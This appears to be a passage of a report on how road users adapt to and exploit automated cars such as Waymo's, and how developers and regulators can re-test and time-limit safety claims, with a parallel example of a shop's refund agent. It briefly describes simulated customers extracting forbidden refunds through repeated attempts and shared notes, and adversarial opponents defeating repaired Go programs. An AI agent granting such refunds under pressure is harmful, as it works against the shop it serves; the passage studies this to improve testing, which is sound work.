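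Soni and Fox programmed their car as if a collision were as bad as losing 100 seconds, but their participants behaved as if it were as bad as losing 3 seconds. A car that has to keep going 77% of the time hardly yields. A faster car would probably be more unpleasant to be near, though it would have less room to stop. Soni and Fox didn't repeat the crossings with a car that always yields, so their experiment can't show whether people became more cautious because the car kept going.

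Penalties also affect people who step out by mistake, and Camara and Fox consider the legal status of even mild penalties unclear. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, a commentary, argues against water guns because they would eventually soak an innocent person. It prefers a loud alarm or a remote operator's voice, which would embarrass the offender and might help make such behaviour socially unacceptable.

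Delay is probably the safest penalty. Suppose a driver who takes an automated car's turn at a stop sign saves 4 seconds if the car waits, and loses 6 if both start and have to stop again. Drivers who take the car's turn will lose time on average if the car starts anyway more than 40% of the time. The car can start on its turn and still brake for anybody in its way.

### Waymo's change of style

Waymo's cars now go more often when it is their turn. In 2015, when Waymo was still a Google project, its leader said the prototypes were "a little more cautious than they need to be". Google was already teaching them to creep forward at stop signs, according to Fortune (2015). Human drivers had rear-ended the cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents.

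Ten years later, people in San Francisco could easily see the change. SFist reported in June 2025 that Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes two cars that changed lanes together in a tunnel and another that changed lanes without signalling. Bindley said in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to let the other go every time. A Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn.

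Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said they had to be for Waymo to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, for example. Ludwick's colleague David Margines had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and delivering passengers on time. He says in Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* that there was no such trade-off, because an assertive driver is more predictable and blends in. Margines also told reporters that the change had made the cars safer, though SFist had not seen the data.

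Neither manager gave exploitation as the reason or said how other drivers had responded. The evidence that assertiveness deters people is therefore indirect. In Broaddus and colleagues' experiment, human drivers went first less often when they met a car that imitated people than when they met one that always yielded. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) finds that pedestrians yield more to vehicles that approach fast at close range, but these pedestrians were simulated.

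#### Criticism and regulation

Some residents preferred the way the cars drove before. One told Bindley he was surprised when a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, calls the change bizarre for a company that markets itself on safety. Waymo says its cars are meant to respect the rules of the road, and reports that they have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

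In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also opened a probe into how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo issued a recall in December for a software fix. In January 2026 NHTSA opened a separate probe after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), by November NHTSA was asking whether the school-bus fix had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said every car had the fix.

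Roadworks caused a second series of problems. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a June recall after cars drove past ramp closures. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day one tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the driverless cars from freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every city. At the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 of its cars over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

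None of these reports attributes the failures to the more assertive driving. A car that moves off sooner might leave a school bus too early, but it might also have misread the bus's signals. Waymo could find out by running the same scenes with the old and new driving styles, without changing anything else in the software. Adaptation doesn't explain the failures either, since traffic cones don't adapt to the car. Scripted tests therefore suit these failures well, and Waymo's record with them shows that a repair can fail even when no other agent adapts to it.

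### The other remedies

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* ends by asking whether automated cars should vary their behaviour slightly so that drivers can't exploit them systematically, but it offers no design or test. Random play works in rock-paper-scissors because the players want opposite things, whereas most people on a road want to predict the car so that they can avoid it. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that some drivers braked late because they couldn't predict it. If a developer does try varying the car's behaviour, it would be sensible to vary only who goes first when a few seconds are at stake, and never how the car brakes in an emergency. Even then, a car that always goes when it has right of way deters exploitation at least as well and is easier to predict.

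An **unmarked car** benefits from people's doubts about human drivers. The evidence is again indirect. Labelling a car as automated shortened gaps in the Dutch field test but not in two simulator studies. Hiding that a real car is automated would be harder than leaving off a sticker, because Waymo's cars carry a spinning sensor on the roof and people can also recognise an automated car by how it drives. The protection would wear off as automated cars became common. Police and rescue crews also need to know when nobody is at the wheel.

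**Enforcement** needs only a small chance of punishment. To someone who values time at $20 an hour, saving 10 seconds is worth about 6 cents, so a $50 fine outweighs the gain if the chance of paying it is above one in 900. The cars' cameras could supply the evidence, and number plates would identify drivers. Identifying pedestrians would take facial recognition, which Changing Lanes argues no Western city would accept for this purpose. It also notes that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have all decriminalised jaywalking since 2020. Fines also can't deter legal behaviour, such as some tight merges.

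**Larger margins** cause delays. The cut-in study recommends at least 2 metres of extra room when a car in the next lane could move over. That figure rests on the study's doubtful gap measurements, and the extra room may encourage drivers to cut in. Changing Lanes predicts that if cities accept the exploitation, the delays will spread to buses, deliveries and ambulances.

But unlike the other remedies, margins can keep a car safer than a human driver however many people step out, as in the earlier pedestrian example, provided the car stops reliably enough at the gaps they might choose. It is therefore reasonable to start by securing the margins, and then let the car claim its turn where the only risk is delay.

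### Why the old measurements no longer apply

Suppose a developer replaces a car that always waits at stop signs with one that takes 80% of its turns. With the old car, 60% of drivers took its turn, and one such case in 100 led to hard braking. With the new car, one case in 20 leads to hard braking when both go. Once drivers have learned this, only 10% still try. (All these numbers are invented.)

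| Hard braking per 1,000 of the car's turns | Drivers used to the old car | Drivers used to the new car |
|---|---|---|
| Old car | 6 | – |
| New car | 24 | 4 |

Testing the new car against drivers recorded around the old one gives 24, which leads the developer to reject a change that would eventually have helped. Assuming that everybody has adapted gives 4, but this leaves out the first weeks, when people still expect the car to wait. Both figures are useful if the report says which period each describes. Visitors may never adapt, so the left-hand column may always apply to them. A slow rollout exposes fewer people to the new car, but it also slows learning, because most of the cars people meet still wait.

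The same problem affects the real data. The cut-in study's recordings probably come from a time when Waymo's cars were still very deferential, so the gaps it measured may not reflect how drivers treat the cars now.

People can also find a new way to exploit each remedy:

| Remedy | What people might do next | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim more turns | Start earlier to beat the car | Hard braking on both sides |
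| Vary behaviour | Edge forward to see what it does this time | Abandoned moves, and collisions during them |
| Remove markings | Recognise it by its driving | Gaps after a few seconds of watching it |
| Fine offenders | Switch to legal moves, or to places without cameras | The same behaviour elsewhere |
| Leave more room | Cut in more often | Cut-ins per kilometre, and how hard the car brakes |

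### A re-test sequence

1. Freeze the new version. Before testing it, write down the highest acceptable harm rate and how people are likely to respond.
2. Repeat the scripted tests, including every situation that an earlier repair was supposed to fix.
3. Run the new version against counterparts measured around the old one. This estimates harm in the first weeks.
4. Train new opponents against the new version, with at least the budget that the old ones had. The repaired Go programs beat the opponents they had trained against and then lost to new ones.
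5. Release the new version in one area and keep the old one in a similar area. Record gaps, step-outs and hard braking in both until the figures level off.
6. Put the newly measured behaviour into the simulator and estimate the harm rate again. If it is too high, change the car and return to step 1.

The developer can stop changing the car when new road data from each of two successive periods show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below the limit, and opponents with twice the training budget can't push the rate above it. For a limit of 20 injuries per million encounters, a period with no injuries needs about 150,000 encounters to reach that confidence.

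One passing period isn't enough, because a developer who keeps trying will eventually pass by luck. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, each period has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten periods passes is about 40%. Requiring two passes in a row lowers the chance over ten periods to about 2%. Any change to the car's driving restarts the count.

The developer should also set a rule for when to give up on a kind of remedy. If, say, three versions in a row fail, the developer can keep the car out of the situations where people exploit it until a different kind of remedy is ready to test.

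## State the claim and keep checking it after release

A car that passes two periods in a row has met its injury limit among the people who used the road in those months. The sentence "the system causes fewer than 20 injuries per million encounters" doesn't mention those people, so readers will take it as a fact about the car alone. Anyone making a claim that is meant to hold while people adapt should also state who the road users were, how long they had to learn, and what would make the figure outdated.

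### Two claims, before and after

All the figures in these claims are invented. The car fails to stop for one in 10,000 of the people who step out in front of it, as in the earlier pedestrian example. Its developer might first write:

> The system injures fewer than 20 pedestrians per million encounters.

A fuller version could read:

> Version 4.2 injures fewer than 20 pedestrians per million encounters on city streets in Phoenix. From March to August 2026 it injured 5 in a million encounters, so the rate was below 11 per million with 95% confidence. Most of the pedestrians in these encounters had shared the streets with earlier versions for over a year, and 5% stepped out in front of the car. The developer also trained simulated pedestrians, rewarded for saving time, against the frozen software in ten runs of 50 million steps, and the worst run reached 14 injuries per million encounters.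 This claim, dated 15 September 2026, lapses on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the driving software changes, the cars enter another city, or more than 10% of pedestrians step out in any month.

The 10% threshold is half of this car's break-even step-out rate. Before release, the developer should choose the threshold and decide what happens when the claim lapses, because it will be under pressure to explain away a bad month afterwards. For example, the cars might keep driving at a lower speed while the developer repeats the tests.

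For a shop's refund agent, the short version might be:

> The agent grants fewer than 2 forbidden refunds per 1,000 conversations.

And the longer one:

> Version 3 of the agent, with the refund policy of 1 November 2026, grants fewer than 2 forbidden refunds per 1,000 conversations with people who have not practised against it. It granted 4 in 5,000 test conversations with 400 paid participants, who could keep any money it refunded. Simulated customers who remembered earlier refusals got forbidden refunds more often. Within 50 conversations, 30% of them got one, and 55% did when they could read notes left by others. No test included customers' own AI agents. The claim lapses on 31 January 2027, or earlier if the model, its instructions or its tools change, if more than 4% of refused customers start a new conversation in any week, or if AI agents make up more than 5% of customers. This claim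 is dated 15 November 2026.

The middle of this claim gives a shop a reason to limit how often one account may ask. The short version does not, but a developer will be tempted to use it because the middle is unflattering. The longer claim also includes two measures of harm, because a rate per conversation looks low even if a persistent customer nearly always succeeds eventually.

### Indicators that move before injuries do

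The lapse conditions use events that happen far more often than injuries, because by the time injuries show that people have adapted, some have already been hurt. For a car, these could be the share of cut-ins under 10 metres, the share of pedestrians who step out, or how often other drivers take the car's turn at a stop sign. For an agent, a developer can count customers who start again after a refusal, or successful conversations that contain the same unusual wording, which suggests that somebody has posted a trick.

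Suppose the share of cut-ins under 10 metres starts at 51.8% and rises to 68.0%. (These are the shares that the gap study found in front of human drivers and in front of Waymo's cars.) To compare two periods, a tester needs about this many cut-ins in each:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and p̄ is their average, 59.9%. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The numerator is about 3.74 and the denominator is 0.0262, so the tester needs 143 cut-ins in each period. A fleet of any size would record that many quickly.

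Fatal crashes are at the other extreme. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, leaving out motorways. That is 0.022 per million miles, or one in 45 million. For rare events, the formula simplifies to

miles per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates. If the rate rises by the same proportion as the cut-ins did, about 31%, then r₂ is 0.029 and each period has to cover about 8.4 billion miles. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week at its 170-million-mile update. At that pace, one period would take 40 years. A car with a fifth of the human rate would need five times as many miles.

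| What the tester watches | Rise to detect | Needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cut-ins under 10 metres | 51.8% → 68.0% | 143 cut-ins |
| The same share, with a smaller rise | 51.8% → 55% | about 3,800 cut-ins |
| Pedestrians who step out | 5% → 10% | about 430 encounters |
| Refused customers who start again | 2% → 4% | about 1,100 refusals |
| Injury crashes, at Waymo's present rate | 0.67 → 0.88 per million miles | about 280 million miles |
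| Fatal crashes, at the human rate | 0.022 → 0.029 per million miles | about 8.4 billion miles |

These figures are minimums because the formula treats every event as independent. If 143 cut-ins all happen at the same motorway exit, they may reflect that exit more than drivers in general. Repeated checking also raises the risk of false alarms. A tester who compares each month with the baseline for a year, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has up to a 46% chance of at least one when nothing has changed. Lowering the monthly risk to about 0.4% brings the yearly risk back to 5%, but requires more data.

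#### Does the indicator have anything to do with harm?

An indicator that moves early is useful only if harm tends to follow. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of some candidate indicators on an American collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Each indicator's score is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks riskier by that indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

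That is good evidence that short distances mark dangerous moments, but weaker evidence that a fleet will have more crashes next year if short distances become more common this year, particularly when the car behind is automated and reacts faster than a person. In the gap study, most of the short gaps were not shrinking. It would help to pair each measure of behaviour with a measure of how hard the situation was for the car, such as the share of cut-ins after which it had to brake sharply.

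A developer can also improve an indicator without making anybody safer. If the car follows the vehicle ahead more closely, fewer drivers will have room to cut in, and the number of short cut-ins may fall while the risk rises. The tester should therefore keep tracking injuries and minor collisions, even though those counts take longer to show a change.

### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence against alarm about adaptation comes from roads where everyone was free to adapt. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers on ordinary streets in the same places.

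| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts these crashes whoever was at fault, so the figures include any that people caused by taking advantage of the car.

The trend says more about adaptation than the level does. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than the benchmark, and at 271.3 million the figure was 93%. For injury crashes of all kinds, the reduction was 82% at both 170 million and 271 million miles, so the roughly 100 million miles in between must have been about as safe as the earlier ones. The same arithmetic for airbag deployments gives a reduction of about 80% in the newer miles, compared with 83% before, but with so few crashes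 this could easily be chance. (Both calculations assume that the benchmark stayed roughly the same.)

Waymo says its performance "remained robust" even though its operating environment had changed substantially, with airport trips and a new city (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026). If exploitation had become a major cause of injuries, these totals should have shown some sign of it.

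#### What independent researchers found

Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, read the reports of 977 incidents with automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, whereas growing exploitation would raise it. However, these rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, respectively, and Waymo changed its software over that period.

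The two sources agree well on injuries overall, but less well on San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76% fewer, and only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Much of the gap comes from the benchmarks, which are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for the IIHS. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the size of the advantage in San Francisco depends on them.

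Teoh and colleagues add several cautions. Their judgements about the reports were subjective. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car safe. They also warn that the results may not apply to new places or other companies. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

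#### How much room is left

The record also shows in which types of crash adaptation would erase Waymo's advantage first. For each type, dividing the benchmark by Waymo's figure gives the factor by which crashes would have to rise before Waymo lost its advantage.

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Rise needed to reach the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 13-fold |
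| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 27-fold |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 2-fold |

Pedestrians would have to change their behavior a great deal to erase Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers, and that advantage looks larger still at intersections. It is thinner in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of the benchmark's. In the IIHS data, another driver hit the Waymo in 13 of the 15 such crashes between two vehicles. Waymos were hit this way at a rate 40% below the human one, but the uncertainty runs from 65% below to 3% above. If drivers come to follow automated cars more closely, as they did behind Lyft's, injuries would appear in these crashes. An assessor who can monitor only one kind of counterpart should probably start with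 the driver behind.

#### From the past to the future

In the report's notation, Waymo has measured H(π, σ₁) directly, averaged over many versions of its software and everyone who encountered them. The measurements already reflect whatever people had learned by June 2026. For those cities and years, this is stronger evidence than any simulation, and it makes rapid, widespread and injurious exploitation very unlikely.

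Waymo's record can't show what people will do next. Most of them had little practice with the cars. In the IIHS study, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile that Waymo drove, although residents of central districts will have met the cars much more often than that ratio suggests. A habit that helps someone once a week may become common when it helps at every junction. A weakness can also go unnoticed for years, as KataGo's did. Much of the record also dates from before Waymo's cars became more assertive.

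The effect on deaths is also still unknown. Waymo says its mileage is too low to test for a difference in fatal crashes. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 271 million miles of driving would result in about six involvements in fatal crashes, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

Cumulative totals are slow to show a change, because each new month is a small part of the whole. If the injury rate doubled for the next 20 million miles, Waymo's overall figure would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.72. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can calculate rates for shorter periods, but it doesn't publish cut-ins or step-outs with that data.

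### What the rules require

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, comes closest to the lapse conditions above. Developers who follow it support a *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, with *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator tests one claim in the argument by comparing a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, something in the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. Developers set the thresholds themselves, so the step-out rate will get an indicator only if somebody has noticed that the safety case relies on it.

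#### The United Nations

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving, one under each of its international agreements. The rules require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems for the driving system's whole life, and to monitor and report how it performs on the road (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on these duties and the safety case than on strict tests with pass marks (session record in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

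This is a better basis for dealing with adaptation than a track test on its own or a comparison with a model driver. If people change how they behave around a car and more of them get hurt, the monitoring should detect the rise in injuries, whatever the cause. Whether it detects the change in behaviour before the injuries occur depends on which indicators manufacturers have to report, and those are still being worked out. The Commission's paper on indicators and its proposals to amend the monitoring rules both date from October 2026.

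Neither set of rules binds manufacturers everywhere yet. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The second, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, applies in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. In the United States, NHTSA is for now updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

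#### Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, provides for checks throughout a vehicle's life. The government's consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, describes these as type approval, followed by authorisation to drive without a human, and then continuing regulation with powers to monitor safety data and enforce compliance. The Act's standard is a careful and competent human driver. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, lists interaction with other road users among the five themes of the draft safety principles.

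Most of this is not yet in operation. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put them before Parliament in 2027. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations. It also says the principles will guide annual assessments of how self-driving vehicles perform overall. Yearly checks suit slow changes in habit but are too slow for a trick that spreads online.

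#### General AI models

No major rule for general AI models appears to require new tests just because users or other agents have changed. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one. Both triggers concern the model itself, so neither applies if the model stays the same while millions of people learn to manipulate it.

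The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Developers who sign it must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold, which is very close to a lapse condition. They must also update their report to the regulator if the justification has been seriously undermined. The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model and developments that make earlier tests less valid. A new habit among users or a market full of other companies' agents could arguably count as either, but the Code doesn't mention them. It covers only large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, so it doesn't apply to the refund agent.

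The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor them after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The Act sets no threshold at which such an analysis must lead to a new test, so a provider that wants a threshold has to write one into its own monitoring plan.
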